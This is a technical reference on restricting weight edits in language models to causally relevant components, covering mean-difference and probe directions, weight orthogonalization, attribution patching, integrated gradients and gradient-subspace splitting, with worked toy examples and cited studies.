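# Restricting a weight edit to the components that causally drive a model's output

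## Directions, weight edits and the gap between correlation and cause

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. As the model processes a text, it also computes activations, which are intermediate vectors specific to that text. Researchers have found that a behaviour such as answering briefly often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, meaning that activations from texts with the behaviour lie further along the direction than activations from texts without it. They can then edit the weights so that the model's activations lie less far or further along that direction, which often weakens or strengthens the behaviour.

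The usual ways of finding a direction rely on correlation, so part of the direction may drive the output and part may only accompany the behaviour. An edit along the whole direction changes both parts. A restricted edit applies only to selected components of the network, or only along a selected part of the direction. The selection often relies on gradient attribution, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. Restricting the edit is meant to reduce side effects, but an edit confined to a few places may stop working as soon as circumstances change.

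### The residual stream and its components

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, typically thousands of numbers long (4,096 in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta), and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model behind a behaviour, write one layer as two additions:

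$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block brings in information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then works on each position by itself. Since each block only adds to the stream, the vector after the last layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks added. A final matrix converts that vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. The equations leave out a rescaling step called normalization, as is common in interpretability work.

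Each block's output is also a sum of contributions from smaller parts. An attention block consists of heads. A head combines information from earlier positions into a short vector $z$ and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, so its contribution to the stream is $c = W_O z$. An MLP block consists of neurons. A neuron computes a single number $a$, its activation, and multiplies a fixed output vector $w$ by it, so its contribution is $c = a\,w$. For example, a neuron with output vector $(0.6, 0, -0.2)$ and activation 5 adds $(3, 0, -1)$. On another text, the contribution may differ in size or sign, but it is always a multiple of $w$.

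A component is any part of the network that an editor can change separately, such as a head, a neuron, or a row of a weight matrix. A component "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it and "reads" from the stream when it takes it as input. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edits heads and neurons so that irrelevant information disturbs a model's reasoning less. It measures how far a component writes along a direction $d$ of length one by taking the dot product $d^\top c$, where $c$ is the vector the component writes. The component pushes the stream along $d$ if the product is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

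### Mean-difference and probe directions

The simplest direction is a difference of averages. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) computed one for brevity. They ran a model on prompts that call for long answers and on prompts that ask for a very brief summary, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They then averaged each set and subtracted the long-answer average from the brief-summary average. In general, if $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the property and $\mu_0$ is the average without it, the mean-difference direction is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. Dividing $\Delta\mu$ by its length gives a unit vector.

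A probe is a linear classifier that someone trains on activations of the same kind. It computes a score $w^\top h$ from an activation $h$, and training adjusts $w$ until texts with the property score higher than texts without it. The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction. It generally differs from the mean difference, because a good classifier also takes account of how widely the examples scatter. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, work with a family of directions that makes the relation explicit:

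$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, $I$ is the identity matrix, and increasing $\lambda$ reduces the influence of the covariance. When $\lambda$ is very large, the formula gives the mean difference. When $\lambda$ is small, it emphasises coordinates along which each class barely varies, even where the two averages differ only slightly.

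The two directions can differ widely. Suppose the class averages differ by 10 on a coordinate with a within-class variance of 100, and by 1 on another with a within-class variance of 0.01. The mean difference is $(10, 1)$. With $\lambda = 0$ and no covariance between the coordinates, the probe direction is $(0.1, 100)$, about 84 degrees from the mean difference. The gap is often smaller in real cases. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two kinds of direction for compassion in a Llama model (1 would mean identical directions). For honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlap more, the figure was 0.80.

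Both calculations use activations from one layer and a label for each text, and neither uses the model's output directly. If the labels don't come from the model's own answers, scrambling every later layer would leave both directions unchanged. Each direction reflects whatever accompanies the property at that layer. Prompts that ask for brevity share certain words, a certain tone and perhaps a narrower range of topics, and all of these can contribute to the direction along with anything that makes the answer shorter.

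The mean difference tends to be the better direction for changing behaviour. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, describes how a trained classifier can find the wrong direction when the statements also vary in some feature unrelated to truth. Its mean-difference directions classified about as accurately and had more causal influence on the output. Sadeghi and Becker made the same comparison on three models, holding the side effect fixed. For truthfulness, the best-classifying direction in the family they tested shifted the models' preference between true and false answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it did about as well as the mean difference. The ranking therefore depends on the concept, and the mean difference is still only a correlation, even though it works more often.

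### A feature that the output ignores

The smallest example has a stream of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output measure $m$, the number whose change we want to explain, is the difference between two answers' logits, and the later layers compute it as $m = 3h_1$. The value of $h_2$ is always 1 for texts with the property and always 0 for texts without it. The value of $h_1$ also averages 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others, but it varies widely within each group.

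A probe will pick out $h_2$, which classifies every text correctly, but setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change $m$ for any text. The mean difference is $(1, 1)$, which gives equal weight to the coordinate that affects $m$ and the one that doesn't. Removing the component along this direction from a text at $(2, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, so $m$ falls from 6 to 1.5. The edit also changes $h_2$ from 1 to $-0.5$, which will matter if some other computation uses $h_2$. Removing only the first coordinate would bring $m$ to zero and leave $h_2$ unchanged. The restricted edit therefore works better in this example, but it assumes that someone already knows which coordinate affects $m$.

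Trained networks contain such inert features. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer, and a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. They also trained networks to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, but probes recovered it with 78–83% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors. A general language model has learned from all kinds of text, so it presumably encodes many properties that have no effect on any given answer.

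*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes a trained transformer that closely resembles the two-number example. The four-layer network predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states, and to predict well it must track how probable each state is. The correct prediction can be calculated for any set of probabilities, so the effect of an intervention can be checked exactly. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the probabilities from the activations almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but moving the activations along the probe's directions to represent different probabilities barely changed the output. A second probe, trained with a penalty on large weights, had about 40 times the decoding error. Interventions with it nevertheless brought the output close to the correct prediction, with roughly a hundredth of the error of interventions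 with the first probe.

The explanation fits in one formula. Take the directions along which the activations vary independently of each other. The weight that the probe gives to one of them is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets an enormous weight as soon as it has the slightest covariance with the target. In the toy transformer, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unpenalized probe's squared weight. Testing on fresh data did not expose the problem: there the unpenalized probe still decoded about ten times better than the penalized one, and it was still inert. Emneby and colleagues saw a similar pattern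 when they probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, although in that model fresh data did show that the unpenalized probe was unreliable. In both models they chose the size of the penalty by trying interventions, so a causal test, and not decoding accuracy, picked the good probe.

A feature in an MLP block can also have no effect because the block's output matrix removes it. The neurons' activations reach the residual stream only through this matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction $v$ among those activations causally disconnected when $W_{\text{out}} v = 0$. The activations can vary strongly along $v$ from one text to the next, and a probe can detect that variation, but none of it reaches the residual stream.

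A statistically significant probe score doesn't show that a direction causes the behaviour either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions associated with a model giving up its answer. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.632, well above the scores from shuffled labels, but removing its direction did not change the behaviour. In another model, where the probe scored 0.778, removing the direction reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a probe score above which removing the direction changes behaviour.

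Most directions that anyone would want to edit probably mix components that cause the model's output with components that only correlate with it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, which they had instructed to give false answers. Removing the whole probe direction flipped the model's True or False answer on 18.1% of statements. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of 16,384. Removing the 16 dictionary features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.8% of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both alignment and the output's sensitivity to them flipped 12.1%, about two thirds of the full effect, while removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%. This result comes from one model at one layer,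 but it suggests that a small part of a direction can carry most of its causal effect, and that alignment alone is a poor way to find that part.

Researchers have long warned that a model may not use a property that a probe can decode. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes one study in which a model used the features that probes had found and another in which it did not always use them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the warning, noting that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode.

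### Steering at run time and editing the weights

A direction can change a model in two ways. Activation steering adds it to the stream while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the added vector. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector. The added vector is the same for every input, even when the text is unrelated to the behaviour.

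A projection works differently. It measures how much of $d$ the stream already contains and subtracts exactly that amount:

$$h' = h - d(d^\top h)$$

Projecting out $d$ changes nothing if the stream has no component along $d$, unlike adding a constant offset. Glass and colleagues point out that this difference determines which operation can be built into the weights. A matrix's contribution to the stream depends on its input, so it cannot supply a constant offset (a bias vector could, but many current models have none). A projection is linear, so it can be merged into the preceding matrix.

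The result is weight orthogonalization, which Fu and colleagues apply to selected heads and neurons. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the stream, $z$ its input, and $d$ a direction with length one, so that $d^\top d = 1$. The matrix adds $Wz$ to the stream, and the amount of that along $d$ is $d^\top W z$. Subtracting this amount along $d$ gives

$$Wz - d(d^\top W z) = (I - dd^\top)Wz$$

The equation holds for every $z$, so an editor can put the subtraction into the matrix once and for all:

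$$W' = (I - dd^\top)W$$

To check that the new matrix can't write along $d$, multiply it by $d^\top$:

$$d^\top W' = d^\top W - (d^\top d)\,d^\top W = d^\top W - d^\top W = 0$$

The edited matrix adds nothing along $d$ for any input. For any vector $e$ perpendicular to $d$, the same calculation gives $e^\top W' = e^\top W$, so the edit leaves the matrix's output along $e$ unchanged. The vector $d$ must have unit length. If its length were 2, $d^\top d$ would be 4 and the edited matrix would write $-3$ times the original amount along $d$. In the two-number example, with $d = (1, 0)$, the edit sets the first row of $W$ to zero.

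For a single neuron, the matrix is its output vector, and the edit becomes $w' = w - d(d^\top w)$. Adding a scaling factor $a$ gives $W' = W - a\,dd^\top W$, which removes a fraction $a$ of what the matrix writes along $d$. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies it instead. Amplification can only enlarge what a component already writes, so it cannot create a behaviour from nothing, whereas a run-time offset may.

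The guarantee covers only the edited matrix. To keep $d$ out of the residual stream, an editor has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding matrix. A restricted edit leaves most of these matrices unchanged, so the other heads and neurons still write along $d$ and later layers still read it. Whether the behaviour changes then depends on how much it depended on the edited components.

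Success with run-time steering is weak evidence about a weight edit, which needs its own tests. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in activation in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At the natural scale, steering had very little effect. Steering with such large vectors shows that the output can be changed, but not whether the model normally produces that output in the same way. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between weight changes and activation shifts, but it is a first-order approximation that may fail for large changes.

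### Precision and fragility

An edit has an on-target effect, which is the intended change, and off-target effects, which are all the other changes it causes, such as worse arithmetic or clumsy phrasing. Precision is how small the off-target effects are for a given on-target effect. Fragility is how much of the on-target effect disappears under new wording, new formats or further training.

An edit's precision is a poor predictor of its fragility. An edit to three neurons might leave the rest of the model's abilities intact but fail whenever a user rephrases the request, because other neurons handle the new phrasing. An edit to every layer might survive rephrasing but make the model somewhat less fluent. Tests of precision therefore use tasks that the edit should have left alone, while tests of fragility measure the target behaviour under changed conditions.

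Comparing two weight edits at the same scaling factor can make the weaker one look more precise, because raising the factor usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects. Suppose one edit cuts an unwanted behaviour by 60 percentage points and lowers a mathematics test score by 6 points, while another cuts the behaviour by 20 points and lowers the score by 2. The second edit has a third of the side effect, but if the first were scaled down until it also cut the behaviour by 20 points, it might lower the score by 2 points as well, or only 1. Restricted edits change fewer components and so tend to be weaker at the same scaling factor, which favours them in this kind of comparison.

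The remedy is to compare methods at an equal intended effect or an equal side effect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma models, mostly forms of activation steering, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Since the intended effect and the side effects generally rose together with strength, they drew a curve for each adjustable method instead of judging it at a single setting. Sadeghi and Becker hold the side effect equal and compare the directions' intended effects. They measure the side effect as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and they warn that directions with the same average may still disrupt particular tasks to different degrees. For weight edits, it is more natural to hold the intended effect equal and compare side effects, since whoever makes an edit usually starts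 from the change they need.

To measure fragility, Yang and colleagues divide a method's improvement on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by its improvement on prompts in English. They found that the target effect often carried over to unfamiliar prompts, but the side effects got worse, mainly in fluency and in how well the answers fitted the question. A precision score from familiar prompts may therefore not hold on unfamiliar ones.

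For further training, Glass and colleagues compute the share of the effect that is left. With $L$ for the average length of an answer,

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{after training}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{edited}}}$$

A value of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model returned to its original behavior. Amplifying the brevity direction in the weights of five models shortened answers from 108 to 61 tokens on average. The models were then trained further on general instruction data. On average 73% of the effect survived, but the amount varied widely between models. One Llama model kept all of it. In Qwen3-14B the edit had cut answers from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and training brought them back to 26.8, so only 29% remained. SOLAR-10.7B lost the effect completely. Further training by reinforcement learning, on different data, left the brevity of all five models almost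 unchanged or slightly increased it.

Across these runs and a parallel set on a different behaviour, further training reversed less than 1% of the edit. Where the old behaviour returned, the edit was still in place, so inspecting the weights doesn't show whether an edit is fragile. Glass and colleagues did not test restricted edits, but the finding bears on them too. An edit to a handful of components leaves more routes for a behaviour to return by, which might make it more fragile. But if the chosen components really are the ones that drive the output, further training might have little else to work with. Because these arguments conflict, experiments are needed to test whether confining an edit to the causally selected part of a direction or a network reduces the off-target effects at an equal on-target effect, and to measure how much of the on-target effect remains when the wording, the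 format or the rest of the weights change.

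## How a gradient selects part of a direction or part of a network

The direct way to choose components for a restricted edit is to change one at a time and measure the output, but a large model has too many components for that. A gradient gives a rough estimate of all these measurements from a few runs of the model. It can also separate the part of a direction that affects the output from the part that doesn't.

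### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should continue with "Mary". In the altered prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the altered prompt with one component's activation replaced by the stored value. If the output measure rises, that component carries information about which name is correct. Anything the two prompts share cancels out, so this test can't find the components that recognise that a name should come next.

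Patching also works in the other direction. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, copy activations from the altered prompt into the original one and measure how much the answer suffers. This is closer to a weight edit that removes something. If $a$ is the component's activation in the run under study and $a'$ is the replacement, then $\delta = a' - a$ is the change, and the effect of the patch is

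$$\Delta = m(a + \delta) - m(a)$$

where $m$ is the output measure after the model has recomputed all later layers.

Each patch needs its own forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each activation would take 2.7 billion forward passes, and these would have to be repeated for many pairs of prompts to get a reliable average.

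### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the later layers with a straight-line approximation:

$$\hat\Delta = \delta^\top \nabla_a m$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ contains the derivative of the output measure with respect to each number in the activation. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, produces this gradient for every component at once and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The method therefore needs two forward passes to obtain $a$ and $a'$ and one backward pass for the gradients. After that, each component's score is a dot product. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 when scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

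The scores are additive within a layer, so an attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because patching an early head changes what later heads receive.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out what the straight line misses:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

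$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, and the remainder grows at most with the cube of the size of $\delta$. Doubling the patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error term, so the method is better suited to small changes. Nanda found it a decent approximation for the outputs of single heads but a bad one for the whole residual stream. Differentiating a second time gives the leading error term and takes one forward and two backward passes.

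Measuring a few components exactly is a remedy that takes less compute. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a sample of components and add the sample's median error to the estimates for the components they haven't measured. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues also patch the top candidates, in order of their estimates. Both procedures use the gradient to shortlist components for exact measurement, since some of its estimates are far from the measured effects.

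Checking the highest-scoring components catches those that scored too high, but misses those that wrongly scored near zero. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of these misses, cancellation and saturation. As an example of cancellation, suppose a component raises the output measure by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $5.0 - 4.95 = 0.05$, a tenth of the true effect. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In saturation, the output responds to large changes in an activation but not to small ones.

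### Integrated gradients and edge scores

If an output measure is $m = \min(a, 1)$, and the activation $a$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. But the function is flat at $a = 2$, so its gradient there is zero and attribution patching gives a score of zero.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line between a baseline $x'$ and the actual value $x$. The score of coordinate $i$ is

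$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. In practice a sum replaces the integral. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the score is 0.8.

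Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, give the method's main property as completeness, which means that the scores of all coordinates add up to $m(x) - m(x')$. Integrating along a single component's own activation therefore gives exactly the activation-patching effect. According to the notes, the method usually takes 50 to 300 forward passes, and the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically. Zhang and Wang report that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

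Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components instead of the components. An edge runs from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ that receives its output, and a circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for a behaviour. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). The score of an edge is $(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$, where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of a loss $L$, such as $-m$, with respect to the input of $v$. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

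Hanna and colleagues combined this with integrated gradients and called the result EAP-IG:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. Because the blending happens at the input, all edges share the same $K$ runs. Hanna and colleagues use $K = 5$, so computing the gradients takes five forward and five backward passes. A variant that blends the components' outputs instead must go through the model layer by layer, so it needs more compute for deeper models, and the circuits it found were roughly as good.

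They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the altered prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of the plain edge method. The gap was wide for subject–verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. The plain method had given too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, and the circuit doesn't work without that edge.

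EAP-IG ranked the few most important edges better, but its errors were not consistently smaller, so more accurate estimates don't explain the improvement. Averaging the gradients at the two prompts did as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from using gradients from more than one point.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing facts in language models, uses EAP-IG to find the circuit to edit and cites saturation as the reason for not using the plain method. The plain score it describes multiplies the gradient by the activation itself, not by the difference in activation between two prompts. Apart from the sign, this estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero.

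### The two factors in a weight edit's effect

Weight orthogonalization is also a patch, but the replacement value comes from the component itself. If component $u$ writes $c_u$ to the stream, orthogonalizing it against a unit vector $d$ changes what it writes by $\delta = -d(d^\top c_u)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the stream at the point where $u$ writes. Putting $\delta$ into the attribution-patching formula gives

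$$\Delta m \approx g^\top \delta = -(g\cdot d)(d\cdot c_u)$$

This derivation and the numerical examples below are this reference's own. The first factor, $g\cdot d$, is how sensitive the output measure is to a push along $d$. The second, $d\cdot c_u$, is how far the component writes along $d$. Removing only a fraction of what the component writes along $d$ has that fraction of the estimated effect, and amplifying it reverses the sign. One forward and one backward pass score every component on a prompt, because no second prompt is needed.

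Differentiating with respect to the weights gives the same formula. For one position, the gradient of $m$ with respect to a matrix $W$ with input $z$ is $g z^\top$, and the edit changes the matrix by $-dd^\top W$. The sum of their entrywise products is $-(g\cdot d)(d\cdot Wz)$. The score is therefore the exact rate at which $m$ starts to change as the edit is scaled up from zero. It approximates the effect of the full edit by assuming that this rate stays constant.

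One source of saturation doesn't arise within the edited head, because orthogonalization changes only the head's output matrix. The survey by Zhang and colleagues separates a head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, from its value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. The edited head therefore attends to the same positions as before for a given input, though later heads may attend differently because their input has changed.

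Selection by alignment, as in the work of Fu and colleagues, uses only the second factor. Omitting the first factor, $g\cdot d$, doesn't change the ranking of heads within one attention block at one position of one prompt, because they all write to the same point in the stream and so have the same $g\cdot d$. The same is true of the neurons in one MLP block.

The first factor matters when the candidates are in different layers. Suppose one head writes 5 along $d$ in layer 10, where $g\cdot d$ is 0.1, and another writes 1 in layer 20, where $g\cdot d$ is 2. The first head ranks far higher by alignment, but editing it lowers the output measure by only about 0.5, while editing the second lowers it by about 2.

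It also matters within a layer, because a weight edit acts at every position of every input. The effect on one prompt is a sum over positions $t$:

$$\Delta m \approx -\sum_t (g_t\cdot d)(d\cdot c_{u,t})$$

Suppose a prompt has two positions, and $g\cdot d$ is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. A head that writes 4 along $d$ only at the first position has no first-order effect. Another head in the same block that writes 1 along $d$ only at the second position lowers the output measure by 1, even though it writes a quarter as much.

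Effects with opposite signs can cancel when averaged over prompts. If a head always writes 3 along $d$, but $g\cdot d$ is 1 on half the prompts and $-1$ on the other half, its effects are 3 and $-3$, which average to zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that they don't miss such components. That is sensible for finding components that matter at all. For an edit that should push every answer the same way, a signed average is more useful because it favours components whose effect is consistent.

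The formula can also estimate side effects. One more backward pass computes the gradient of a second output measure, such as the log-probability of the next word in ordinary text, and gives every component an off-target score. An editor could then prefer components with a large on-target score and a small off-target score, which neither alignment nor a single gradient can identify.

### Splitting a direction with a gradient subspace

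A component may write strongly along $d$ mainly because of the part of $d$ that the output ignores. Selecting components doesn't solve this problem, but selecting part of the direction can. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give a recipe for multiple-choice questions. For each training prompt they calculate the gradient, with respect to the stream just before the answer, of the difference between two answer letters' logits. They scale each gradient to length one and stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$. A singular value decomposition then rewrites the matrix:

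$$G = L \Sigma R^\top$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, ordered by how much of the gradients' total squared length lies along each. The first $r$ columns form a matrix $U$, and the subspace they span contains most of the directions to which the output measure is sensitive. Gao and colleagues try $r = 2, 4, 8$ and $16$ and keep the smallest value that captures at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from separate validation prompts. They then split the direction:

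$$d = UU^\top d + (I - UU^\top)d$$

The direction has two parts, one inside the gradient subspace and one perpendicular to it. In the main experiment, the part inside the subspace accounted for 15.4% of the direction's squared length and kept 96.3% of its steering effect.

Averaging the gradients would be simpler, but opposite gradients from different prompts cancel. For example, gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ on two prompts average to zero, although the output is sensitive to the first coordinate on both. The decomposition ignores signs, so it returns the first coordinate.

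The split works for steering because a gradient inside the subspace is perpendicular to the second part, so adding that part to the stream has no first-order effect on the output measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same point about all the logits. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then steering with $v$ and steering with $v + v_0$ give the same logits to first order, so a successful steering vector is one of infinitely many that work equally well. For a single output measure, $J$ has only one row, $g^\top$, and every vector perpendicular to $g$ can serve as $v_0$. Their result is exact only where the later layers behave linearly, and they leave the general case open.

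A projection, by contrast, uses $d$ twice, once to read from the stream and once to write the correction, so the inert part of $d$ can affect how much the projection removes. The following example, also constructed for this reference, uses a stream of two numbers. The output measure depends only on the first, so $g = (1, 0)$ and the gradient subspace is the first axis. The direction is $d = (0.392, 0.920)$, which has 15.4% of its squared length on that axis, the same share as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The stream is at $h = (2, 1)$.

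Projecting out $d$ subtracts $(d\cdot h)\,d$ from the stream. Here $d\cdot h = 0.784 + 0.920 = 1.704$, so the stream changes by $(-0.67, -1.57)$. The restricted edit uses only the output-relevant part of $d$, which is $(0.392, 0)$, or $(1, 0)$ after rescaling to length one. Projecting that out changes the stream by $(-2, 0)$. The table compares these edits with steering at strength 1.

| Edit | Change in the first number (affects the output) | Change in the second number (no effect on the output) |
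|---|---|---|
| Add $d$ | +0.39 | +0.92 |
| Add only the output-relevant part | +0.39 | 0 |
| Project out $d$ | −0.67 | −1.57 |
| Project out the rescaled output-relevant part | −2.00 | 0 |

Dropping the inert part removes the side effect in both additive steering and projection. The intended effect stays the same in additive steering but triples in projection. Rescaling is essential for projection because, with the unscaled vector $(0.392, 0)$ in the formula, the edit would remove only 15.4% of the first number, a change of −0.31.

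To see where the difference comes from, let $s$ be the length of the output-relevant part of $d$, $e$ the unit vector along it, and $q$ the remainder. Projecting out all of $d$ changes the output measure by about

$$-(g\cdot e)\big[\,s^2\,(e\cdot h) + s\,(q\cdot h)\,\big]$$

while projecting out $e$ changes it by about $-(g\cdot e)(e\cdot h)$. The factor $s^2$ weakens the full edit. The second term in the brackets depends on $q\cdot h$, a quantity to which the output measure doesn't respond, and in the example it supplies more than half of the change (0.36 out of 0.67). If the second number were −1 instead of 1, the full edit would slightly raise the output measure, by 0.05. If it were 6, the edit would change the first number by −2.47, more than the restricted edit does. So the restricted edit isn't stronger on every input, but its effect on the output doesn't depend on an irrelevant feature.

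At full strength, the restricted edit moves the stream by 2, while the full edit moves it by 1.70, so the restricted edit does more harm to any other task that relies on the first number. When scaled down to a third of its strength, the restricted edit has the same effect on the output measure as the full edit but moves the stream by only 0.67. The gain in precision therefore appears when the edits are compared at equal intended effect, and it benefits only tasks that use the second number.

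In real models, the gradient subspace usually has several dimensions, and $e$ is only one vector in it. Projecting out the whole subspace would remove more of what the output measure depends on, including much that is unrelated to the behaviour. The gradients also come from one layer and one position, but a weight edit acts at every position, including many where the model may use the same coordinates for something else.

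### Ranking parts of a network from stacked gradients

The same decomposition can rank parts of a network. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with weight gradients and need no altered prompts. They average the gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, which weakens whatever depends on the particular wording. For each attention and MLP block, they then stack the averages from different prompts and decompose them, keeping enough singular vectors to cover 95% of the squared length.

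The method scores each head or MLP matrix by multiplying two numbers. The first measures how closely the block's gradients agree in direction across prompts. The second is the component's share of the leading singular vectors, divided by its number of weights so that large matrices don't score higher just because of their size. On twelve tasks in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or beat edge attribution patching. In GPT-2 small, its ten top-ranked heads for completing the sentence about John and Mary all belonged to the circuit earlier researchers found by hand.

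This score doesn't contain the direction $d$, so using it to choose a weight edit selects components to which the task is sensitive in general, whether or not they write along $d$. It also ignores the absolute size of the gradients, which is needed to compare the effects of edits in different layers. Multiplying all of a block's gradients by a hundred would leave its scores unchanged. The two-factor formula includes both the direction and the gradient size, but it covers only the edit along $d$ and only to first order.

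### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often choose features whose activations are strongly associated with a behaviour, and then intervene on them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that the strength of this association generally doesn't determine the effect of the intervention. They study sparse autoencoder features, but the theorem covers any score that depends only on observed activations and outputs, including correlations, differences of class means and probe weights.

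They define the first-order effect of an intervention as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the change that the intervention makes to it, and $F$ the function that turns the activation into the output. This is the attribution-patching estimate, averaged over prompts. Suppose that in a stream of two numbers the second is zero on every observed text. Then $F = 3h_1$ and $F = 3h_1 + 50h_2$ produce the same outputs on all of them, so every discovery score is the same for both functions. Adding 1 to the second number changes the output by 0 under one function and by 50 under the other.

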